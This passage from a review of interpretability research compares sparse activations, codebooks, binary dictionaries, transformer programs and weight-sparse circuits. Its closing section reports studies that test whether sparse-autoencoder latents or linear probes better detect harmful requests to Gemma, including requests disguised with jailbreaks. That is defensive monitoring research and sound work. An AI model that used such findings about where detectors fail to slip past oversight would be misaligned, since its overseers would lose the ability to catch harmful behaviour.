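$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The fraction is a share between 0 and 1, and units with large activations get most of the total. For example, the activations (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature on a single unit, (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four units, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This creates an incentive during training to put each feature on its own unit.

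The new function made units easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation, which subtracts the average activation from every unit and divides by the standard deviation. They then compared these models with ordinary ones at five sizes. Raters who didn't know which model a unit came from spent a minute or two reading the texts that activated it most. They marked the unit interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of units were interpretable, compared with about 35% in ordinary models of the same size. In the largest model, with 64 layers, 42% were interpretable, compared with 33% in the ordinary model. With 60 units rated from each model, that is a difference of about five units, which could easily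 be chance.

Normalisation also partly undoes the new function's effect. The function shrinks the spread-out pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), but layer normalisation turns this back into exactly (1, −1, 1, −1). A feature can thus look negligible to someone inspecting the units and still reach the next layer at full strength. One of the researchers checked a unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. After normalisation, the unit's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to the description. The check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that the models regained their performance partly by using features that the raters couldn't see. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the raters' test, because it covers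 only strong activations.

### Why sparsity alone can leave units with two meanings

Bricken and colleagues tried to make units readable through sparsity, and went as far as allowing only one unit to be active at a time. Features can't overlap in such a code, but units could still be polysemantic. To explain why, they describe a model with a single on-off unit and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token.

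Language models are trained to reduce cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the unit is active only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but splits its probability equally among three tokens the rest of the time, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit is active for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the unit with two meanings.

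Both the loss function and the shortage of units cause the preference. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, both arrangements have a loss of 0.5. With a separate unit for each feature, the model could predict every token perfectly. But a language model trains on cross-entropy and has far more to represent than it has units. Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would make every unit in a language model stand for one thing.

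### Codebook features

The method of Tamkin and colleagues does make activations discrete. They insert codebooks into a trained model, after its attention heads, its MLPs or both. Each codebook replaces an activation $a$ with the sum of the $k$ learned vectors, or codes, that have the highest cosine similarity to $a$ (the set $S$):

$$a \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_{i\in S} c_i .$$

Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the activations (2, 1) and (4, 2) select the same codes and become identical. A choice of eight codes from a list of 10,000 carries at most 91 bits, compared with 16,384 bits for a vector of 1,024 numbers stored at 16 bits each.

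Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tune the whole model with these bottlenecks in place. For a language model with 410 million parameters, next-token accuracy was 50.5% without codebooks and 46.7% with eight codes per attention head. The model with codebooks did about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. When the researchers froze the 410-million-parameter model and trained only the codebooks, accuracy dropped to 31%. Fine-tuning therefore reorganises the model around the codes, and studying them may reveal little about how the original model worked.

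Tamkin and colleagues tested the codes against known features by training a small model on sequences from an artificial system with 100 states. Each state was written as two digits and could be followed by any of ten others. The MLPs had only 128 units each, but their codebooks contained codes for individual states and for hundreds of combinations of a state and the next digit. The codes detected states with an average precision of 97%, compared with 71% for the best unit at the same recall. Replacing one state's codes with another's in the MLPs shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to those for the other state.

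This is good evidence that the codes are readable and faithful to the new model. But it comes from the version with the tightest bottleneck, which used one code at a time in every codebook. Only 64% of the transitions that version generated were valid, compared with 97% for the original model. With 128 codes at a time, 96% were valid, but each activation was then a sum of 128 codes.

In the language models, codes also predicted simple text patterns, such as years beginning with 2, with over 30% higher average precision than the best units. Tamkin and colleagues note that this comparison may favor codes, because they wrote the patterns to fit codes that already looked interpretable. They could also use codes to steer the generated text. When they replaced every active code in the relevant codebooks with codes for football, the share of texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%.

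However, a discrete code can be active on a different word from the one a reader would expect. One code for fighting was active on "the" but not on the adjacent word "quarrel". In the later layers of the artificial model, several states shared one code, usually because similar tokens were likely to follow them. Tamkin and colleagues also point out that a model can still express degrees by activating several codes together or using different codes for different levels.

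### Transformers that convert into programs

A model that is discrete throughout can be rewritten as ordinary software. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) trains transformers under constraints that make this possible. Every layer reads named variables, such as "token" or "position", and writes its result to a new variable. Each attention head learns a rule for which values match, then either copies a value from the nearest matching position or counts the matches. Each MLP is a lookup table. During training, each choice is a weighted mixture of the options. The researchers gradually sharpen the mixtures until one option has nearly all the weight, and can then translate the network into Python.

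The method found programs with more than 99% accuracy on five of seven small tasks, including reversing and sorting sequences of up to eight symbols and checking whether brackets match. Its accuracy was 76% on ranking symbols by frequency. A program for finding names of people, places and organisations in news text did better than a standard transformer of similar size. But with longer sequences and larger vocabularies, the programs fell more than 50 percentage points behind standard transformers in the hardest case. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the difficulty of training, since people can write correct programs by hand for many of the tasks that the method fails to learn. *Weights to Code* (2026) continues work on the approach by extracting readable programs from a "Discrete Transformer".

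These accuracies are for individual symbols. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) also measured how often the complete answer was correct. For frequency ranking, their best program from the original training method got 83% of symbols right but only 16% of complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75% and 3%.

Readable code also helped the researchers diagnose an error in one program, which labels each symbol in a sequence with the number of times it occurs. The program made no mistakes on the test set, but an automated search found that it failed on seven copies of the symbol 4, giving the answer six. The researchers could see from the code that the program counted to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had needed a seven. They added examples with larger counts and retrained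 five models, all of which then answered correctly on all 335,922 possible inputs.

Frequency ranking was harder to understand. The programs had more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors but not the whole algorithm. In one case, the program counted four 4s correctly, but that count lowered the right answer's score by 8.6 and a wrong answer's by only 1.4. The final classifier computes these scores with continuous weights, and the mistake was in how those weights combined the results of the earlier steps, which were all discrete and readable.

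Making a model's choices discrete can also destroy what it has learned. At one point in training, a model for addition got 90.5% of answers right while still using mixtures, but the program extracted from it then got only 14% right.

### Binary sparse coders

Binary sparse coders avoid these costs to the model because they change only the dictionary. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, were concerned that the exact strength of a latent can carry information that its label leaves out. One ordinary latent in their study responded to Python documentation at most strengths, but its weakest activations occurred in all sorts of text. To remove the difference between strong and weak activations, they added one step to a TopK dictionary:

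$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{Binarise}\big[\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\big] + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Binarise replaces every positive entry with 1 and everything else with 0, so the decoder adds each active latent's direction at a fixed length. In the first section's example, an ordinary dictionary reconstructed the activation (0.8, 0.7, 0, 0.1) as 0.75 × "French", with a squared error of 0.015. Binarise changes the 0.75 to 1, so the reconstruction becomes (1, 1, 0, 0) and the squared error rises to 0.14. Training could shorten the direction to fit this input, but no single length fits both mildly and strongly French text.

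The researchers mostly used skip-transcoders, which are transcoders with an extra linear path that bypasses the latents. They trained binary and continuous versions on two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B, usually on 10 billion tokens. For the smaller model, they varied the number of active latents and repeated each run with three random seeds.

They scored labels for 100 latents from each of four layers with the fuzzing and detection tests of Paulo and colleagues, using a language model as the judge and 50 activating and 50 random passages per latent. Instead of accuracy, Quirke and colleagues report

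$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of activating passages that the judge identified, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. A judge who answered "active" every time would get 100 / 150, or 0.67, so scores near that level mean little.

On the smaller model, binary skip-transcoders matched or beat continuous ones in every layer and at every sparsity on the fuzzing test, in which the judge checks marked tokens. But they reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately, and inserting them into the model harmed its predictions more. Some binary latents were also active extremely often. In one layer, the most frequent binary latent was active on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous latent was active on more than 10%. The researchers could not make sense of that binary latent's activations.

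### How weighting by frequency changes the ranking

A simple average hides this problem because it gives a latent that is active on half of all tokens the same weight as one active on one token in a million. The table shows two invented codes with the same average number of active latents per token.

| Invented code | Latents | Each active on | Label score of each | Simple average | Average weighted by frequency |
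|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off | 9 specific ones | 1% of tokens | 0.9 | | |
| | 1 very frequent one | 51% of tokens | 0.5 | | |
| | all 10 | | | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Graded | all 10 | 6% of tokens | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The on-off code has the better simple average because nine of its ten latents have excellent labels. But the tenth accounts for 85% of all activations, so the code's weighted average is much lower. The simple average is suited to finding a latent for a particular topic, where the other latents can be ignored. For explaining what is active on a given token, the weighted average is more suitable because most activations come from the frequent latents.

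When Quirke and colleagues weighted their scores by frequency, continuous codes did slightly better overall on the smaller model. They suspect that the information an ordinary latent carries in its weak activations had moved into the frequent binary latents. For example, three on-off latents could record a strength from 0 to 7 as a binary number. If the eight values are equally common, each latent is active half the time, and one of them means "the strength is odd", which would be hard to guess from examples. The study doesn't establish that the frequent latents work like this. A direct test would check whether they predict how strongly the matching continuous latents are active.

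The weighted result is also uncertain, because only 100 latents were sampled per layer and one very frequent latent can determine the average. In the larger model, the binary code scored higher even after weighting, by 0.80 to 0.66 on fuzzing and by 0.70 to 0.67 on detection, in which the judge sees whole passages. This comparison used one training run of each kind. The continuous code's weighted scores are about what a judge would get by always answering "active".

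Binary codes also did well on sparse probing. The table gives the accuracy in percent for the smaller model, averaged over three runs. Fine-tuning here means a short extra round of training to reduce the damage the transcoder does to the model's predictions.

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
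| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

Quirke and colleagues write that binary codes were behind before fine-tuning, but their own figures show binary codes ahead in three of the four layers, both before and after fine-tuning. A variant that divides the latents into groups and switches on the largest in each matched the continuous code in the first layer and beat it in the others. These results don't contradict the weighted label scores, because probing selects the latents that work best for a concept, so a few uninterpretable ones do no harm. More generally, *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning, and argues that a unit can meet one and fail another.

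A binary latent for the idea of searching got perfect scores on both tests, yet it stayed off for several instances of "search" in the same passages. Random counterexamples had failed to reveal these misses. Making a latent discrete therefore doesn't ensure that it activates exactly where its label applies. The researchers also sorted binary latents into groups by label score, with about the same total number of activations in each, and removed one group at a time. Removing a group had about the same effect on the model's predictions for nearly all the groups. Only two groups, both with very high scores, had a larger effect, so over most of the range, a latent's label score doesn't predict its importance.

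### Penalising frequent latents

A different training objective might prevent the frequent latents. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, don't fix how many latents can be active on each token. They instead penalise

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of examples in a training batch for which latent $i$ is on. A latent that is on for 1% of the batch adds 0.07 to the sum, while one that is on for half of it adds 0.5. A second penalty discourages latents from switching on and off together.

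Cho and colleagues report that this method avoids dense latents, and in four of five comparisons on small Llama models it produced a larger number of interpretable latents than any other dictionary they tested. In layer 11 of the 1-billion-parameter model, for example, 3,882 latents had a label that fitted at least some new examples, compared with 2,540 for a TopK dictionary. The exception was layer 5, where TopK had more. But the method's average label score and reconstruction accuracy were lower than TopK's in all five comparisons. Cho and colleagues attribute the lower label scores to complex features that are hard to put into words. They show that the method's average becomes the highest of all if they leave out some low-scoring latents, though doing this would raise any dictionary's average.

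Part of the improvement may also come from how Cho and colleagues measure activity. An on-off latent has no activation strength, so they assign it one based on how unusual its value is. A latent that is on for 99% of tokens then counts as strongly active only on the 1% where it is off. This makes dense latents less conspicuous without removing them. When they similarly rescaled the activations of an ordinary dictionary, its average label scores generally improved too, so discreteness isn't the only possible cause.

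In their most informative experiment, they make the code partly graded again by combining groups of on-off values into one number between 0 and 1 before decoding, so that four bits give 16 levels. In layer 11, this reduced the reconstruction error by 40% and the number of active latents from 5,464 to 2,841, while the average label score rose slightly, from 0.360 to 0.376. This fits their suggestion that a binary code splits a continuous attribute, such as a colour value, into several latents. Some of the additional latents in the binary code would then represent parts of one attribute rather than additional features.

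### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Researchers have to work out what each latent in a dictionary means, whereas concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, start with known features. Tamkin and colleagues explain that training these models directly supervises an intermediate layer to match those features. A bird classifier might first score each photograph for concepts such as "spotted breast" and then identify the species from those scores alone. If the scores are graded, they can leak information unrelated to the concept.

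Suppose there are four equally common species. Species A and B have spotted breasts, and C and D have plain ones. A network trained to get both the concept and the species right could give these scores for "spotted breast":

| Species | Graded score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 |
| B | 0.75 | 1 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 |

Every graded score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept looks perfectly accurate. But the final classifier can also identify all four species from this one score, which would be impossible if the score recorded only whether the breast is spotted. The explanation "species A, because its breast is spotted" would be readable but wrong. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the leaked information. The classifier can then only choose at random between two species, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

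Hard concepts can leak too. If the model had a second concept, "long tail", and training rewarded species accuracy more than concept accuracy, the network could mark A and C as long-tailed regardless of their actual tails. The two on-off concepts would then identify all four species again. Comparing the concepts with the photographs would reveal these errors, but not the graded leak. In this case, discreteness makes an explanation easier to verify but doesn't guarantee that it is true. A better way to recover the lost accuracy is to add concepts that really distinguish the species, if people can name them.

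### Where the removed information goes

Information removed from one place thus often reappears in another, whether in activations too small for a rater to notice, in latents that are on for half the text, or in the errors of a concept. These constraints limit the form of a code but don't change the training objective, so training still preserves information that helps to predict the next token or reconstruct an activation, wherever the code allows it. Quirke and colleagues go further and conclude that polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate from neural activations, though they say they can't prove it. Their results fit a more modest explanation equally well, that some features are graded and on-off latents represent them poorly.

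The pattern has exceptions. Some models lost information because they hadn't found another route for all the information they needed. The codebook model with 410 million parameters predicted text less accurately, and the extracted addition program got most of its answers wrong. Counting symbols is a different kind of exception because the task is already discrete, so discrete steps lose nothing. The retrained programs count perfectly, and their steps are readable. The larger SmolLM2 model may be a third kind of exception, if the advantage of its binary code holds up in more than one run.

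Whether discreteness helps therefore seems to depend on the feature. On-off latents would lose little information about weekdays, which Llama appears to represent as seven separate items, but it would take many of them to approximate a single scale, such as the number of characters in a line. Quirke and colleagues suggest dictionaries that mix binary and continuous latents in a proportion determined by the data, but they haven't yet built one.

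## Experiments that force connections to be sparse

A unit can have a clear name and still be hard to explain if too many connections lead into it. Each MLP unit in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, depends on 4,096 inputs. Someone who knew what every input represented would still have to add up thousands of small contributions to see why the unit was active. Researchers can remove most of the connections and leave activations graded, as an alternative to making them discrete.

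In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A unit with only a few connections can't spread a feature over many other units, so the model has to represent features more compactly.

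One of the researchers explains in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that this method guarantees that units interact sparsely. It also removes interference weights, connections that a dense network has only because its features overlap.

The models also had a mild limit on activations. In most places in the network, Gao and colleagues kept the largest quarter of the activations and set the rest to zero. The activations they kept could still take any value.

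### Finding a circuit by pruning

The layers of a transformer pass information through the residual stream, a vector at each word position that every block reads from and adds to. Gao and colleagues call each coordinate of this vector a channel. A node in their circuits is a single MLP unit, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

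The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do it. They gave every node a score, kept the nodes with positive scores, and fixed all the others at their average activation over the training text. They then adjusted the scores to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes. The target was a cross-entropy of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

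Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges, at any given error, as circuits in a dense model that predicted the training text equally well. The sparse model did much worse on the task when the researchers ablated only the circuit.

### Closing a string

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each. The clearest circuit closes a string in code with a quote that matches the opening quote, as in *print("hello")*. They drew the whole circuit, which works in four steps.

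1. Two units in the first MLP detect the opening quote. Unit 863 responds to double quotes and unit 2790 to single quotes. Within the circuit, each reads only one residual channel.
2. Both units write to channels 985 and 460. Channel 985 is positive for either kind of quote, so it marks where the string begins. Channel 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
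3. Several layers later, an attention head matches a "query" from the current token against a "key" from each earlier token. The query is constant and the key comes from channel 985, so the head attends to the opening quote. The "value" that it copies from there comes from channel 460.
4. The head writes the type of quote to channel 83 at the current token, and the model uses it to choose the closing quote.

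The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. (Channels 985 and 460 each count as two nodes, one where the MLP writes to them and one where the attention block reads them.) Its main components have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections are used for something other than this task. Gao and colleagues therefore checked whether the nodes kept their meanings across all the training text. Only some did, including channel 83, which is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere.

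### A graded circuit that predicted new mistakes

Another circuit uses the exact strength of an activation to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets. An attention head averages this channel over all the tokens so far, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

This method can fail when the code is long or when an earlier comment contains an unmatched opening bracket. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Ten tokens into the code, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But after 40 tokens, the average for two brackets is only 0.05, so the model will probably close the nested list with one bracket instead of two. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment raises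 the average, so the model will probably close a flat list with two brackets instead of one.

Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the full, unpruned model. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. The full model's mistakes are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's low error on its own task, because the explanation predicted how the whole model would behave on new kinds of input. The example also shows that people can understand a mechanism that relies on graded activations. But the circuit is less tidy than the one for strings. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers removed some components that seemed redundant. They doubt that anyone could have traced it without examples of the task.

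### What sparse connections cost

Gao and colleagues found that setting more of a model's weights to zero, while keeping the total number of weights fixed, made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights left each unit with fewer connections, and this made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Longer training also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

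The models in this comparison had 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of them, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its more flexible circuits, which suit scattered weights better. Gao and colleagues conclude that the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model.

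Making attention sparse in an existing model takes less compute than training a sparse model from scratch. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added an on-off gate to each link between two tokens and trained the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its prediction error near a target. In OLMo-7B, only 0.44% of the links stayed open, and the cross-entropy rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across the models and tasks they studied, circuits had up to 100 times fewer edges. However, the method only limits which tokens exchange information. The weights inside each block remain dense, so the result doesn't explain what individual units compute.

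### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between it and an existing dense model before every attention block and MLP. The training objective was to keep the output close to the dense model's when a computation starts in one model, passes through a bridge and finishes in the other.

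They then changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. When they changed a channel for quote type from "double" to "single", the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect in the expected direction.

These tests show that the bridge found a direction in the dense model that influences the choice of quote, but not that the dense model goes through the same steps as the sparse one. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) illustrates how hard that is to establish. Sheng and Fu trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer to predict steps in simple logical proofs, then compared circuits from the dense version with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero.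 The two versions seemed to share many of their ten most important attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the ties were broken at random. When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

### When pruning changes the computation

In the February 2026 post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori tried to repeat the main results with small two-layer models that predict simple stories. On two of three tasks, every sparse model had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then ran four tests of whether the circuits described what the full models did.

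The first was the nonsense task described earlier, choosing "is" or "when" by the gender of a name. Training on stories gives a model no reason to learn this rule, but pruning still found an accurate circuit of about 30 nodes. A small circuit with a low error is therefore not enough to show that the full model behaves the same way. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed fewer nodes, about ten, for a similar error.

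For the second test, Drori compared attention in the full and pruned models on the "he" or "she" task. One head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned model. The head still worked after pruning because the search had kept only value nodes that respond almost exclusively to names. The circuit therefore gave the right answer without using attention to find the name.

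The third test compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning. One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one. Another responded to questions only after pruning. A label based on the pruned model would be readable and correct for the circuit, but wrong about the full model, which the circuit is supposed to explain.

The last test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In all the examples used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. If both people are male, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model was right 81% of the time on same-gender sentences, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Drori pruned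 the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the resulting circuits reached the target error. Many of these gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched. Someone using such a circuit to predict the model's behaviour would expect failures that don't occur.

Normalisation layers can also make a pruned circuit look more complete than it is. Suppose 100 nodes each add a little to the score of the correct answer, and pruning keeps five of them. The total activation shrinks, so the final normalisation layer scales up what is left, and the five nodes can appear to have the effect of all 100. When Drori kept the scaling from the full model, circuits needed many more nodes. These circuits handled same-gender sentences better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so the correction doesn't fully solve the problem.

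Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results are weak evidence about whether training with sparse weights is promising. The results also apply less directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. This produced smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful, though it would have required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that averages are an imperfect test too. Early on, they tried giving the supposedly irrelevant nodes real activations from other text, and found this test much harder to pass. However, they correctly predicted the full model's mistakes from their bracket circuit, which would not be possible with many of Drori's circuits.

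A commenter on Drori's post suggests removing random subsets of the discarded nodes, or using the stricter test described earlier, in which an adversary chooses what to remove. An unrestricted adversary could exploit random noise to break a faithful circuit, so the commenter's group makes it choose one set of removals for a whole batch of examples.

Bushnaq and colleagues used such an adversary to decompose a dense model's weights into parts, aiming for only a few parts to matter for any one input. They found some that do a specific job across several attention heads, and used their understanding of others to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. So connections might not have to be sparse from the start if researchers can find a sparse description of them afterwards. Drori proposes improving the pruning method next, then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

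### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problems of pruning is to remove one weight at a time and leave the rest in place. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this for samples of nonzero MLP weights, without choosing a task first. After removing each weight, they ran the model on text like its training data and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. One function returned true whenever the current word was "import" or "from".

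To score a guess, the researchers restored the weight only where the function was true. Let $\ell_0$ be the intact model's loss, $\ell_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $\ell_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where the function is true. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1-\frac{\ell_f-\ell_0}{\ell_\varnothing-\ell_0}.$$

A second measure, the inverse, uses the same formula but restores the weight only where the function is false. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410, restoring it only where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, and restoring it only where the function is false lowers the loss to 2.3409. The recovery is then 0.9, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A weight passed if its best function scored at least 0.75 and was true for at most half of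 the tokens. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because both were trained on the same stories. The sparse model had about six times the share of reliably explained weights. The other two models were trained on Python code or general text, which may differ in how easy they are to describe. The four models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the explanations, although the percentages varied by up to 30 points.

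Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation. The functions could only test nearby tokens, so they would miss a weight whose role depended on meaning or on something much earlier in the text. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. The best function that looked only at the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, but one that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the two units that detect quotes, most of the weights leading into them passed, but one into each unit did not.

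They also point out that a successful function predicts *when* a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight computes. But these scores come from the full model, with only one weight changed at a time, so a search can't have produced them by removing thousands of other nodes.

### Sparse connections without discrete activations

Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits could also work with discrete activations. They replaced each node's activation with one of two values chosen for that node, and measured how much worse the circuit performed. Many circuits still worked, and those from larger models tended to lose less performance. But when the total number of weights was fixed, circuits from models with fewer nonzero weights generally lost more, even though these circuits were smaller. The results were noisy, but they suggest that making connections sparser does not automatically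 make activations more discrete, and may make them less so.

Some nodes that couldn't be reduced to two values were still easy to understand. One in the bracket circuit had three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Others had values that rose steadily through the text, which made attention favour recent tokens.

By making connections sparse, researchers have traced complete mechanisms through a language model, including one that depends on graded activations and that they used to correctly predict new mistakes. Codebooks and binary latents produced items that were easier to name, but did not give researchers a comparable account of how a language model gets from its input to its answer. Arora and colleagues also found small circuits in ordinary dense models, but left the attention blocks unexplained. The closest equivalent with discrete activations is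 transformers that can be converted into Python programs. Some of these programs are just as complete, and reading one similarly revealed an error, but most solve small artificial tasks.

The evidence for sparse connections is also narrow, since it comes from a few circuits in small models, on tasks that involve choosing between two tokens. These experiments didn't compare sparse connections with discrete activations on the same tasks at the same loss of performance, so they can't show which constraint improves understanding more for a given loss.

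## Tests on oversight tasks

People who oversee a model can already train a simple classifier on its activations, search its training data or test its behavior. A sparse or discrete code improves oversight only if it helps them do better than they would with these tools alone. Researchers published several such comparisons in 2025, mostly with sparse autoencoders.

### Detecting a known property

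Given enough examples with and without some property, researchers can train a linear probe, a linear readout whose weights separate the two groups as well as possible. A probe can use every unit in a layer, but it comes with no explanation of what it detects. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse latents could improve on linear probes. They expected a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents to do better when examples were scarce or unreliable.

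They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each text, they passed Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token through a sparse autoencoder. They then trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" texts. They compared it with five methods trained on the original activations, including logistic regression (a standard linear probe) and small neural networks.

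Trying more classifiers makes it more likely that one will do well on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used separate validation data to pick the best classifier for each dataset, then measured its performance on the test data. They did this with and without SAE classifiers among the options. When data were plentiful and balanced, an SAE classifier did best in validation for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including these classifiers slightly lowered average test performance. Including them also didn't help when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. In tests with wrong labels or unfamiliar kinds of text, they compared a single SAE classifier with logistic regression, which did better on average.

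A label that looks accurate can mislead an overseer. For example, a latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99. (The score is the probability that a random text with the phrase ranks above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase.

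Dictionaries with more latents active per token produced better classifiers than sparser ones. Making the code more discrete, by reducing each latent to on or off, made no significant difference.

A 2024 Anthropic study found a slight advantage for latents in detecting biology-related misuse. It used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text rather than its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share on which latents did best rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing classifiers still used only the last token. After the researchers added a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the share fell to 8.7%. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which the researchers were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once they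 found a strong baseline.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran a similar comparison on a task closer to real oversight, detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. To test generalisation, they used datasets, jailbreaks and innocent changes that were not in the training examples.

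An ordinary linear probe scored a near-perfect 0.999 even on the unfamiliar requests. No single latent could separate the training examples as well as the probe, but about 20 latents together could. Those latents also worked on new requests of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar kinds. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

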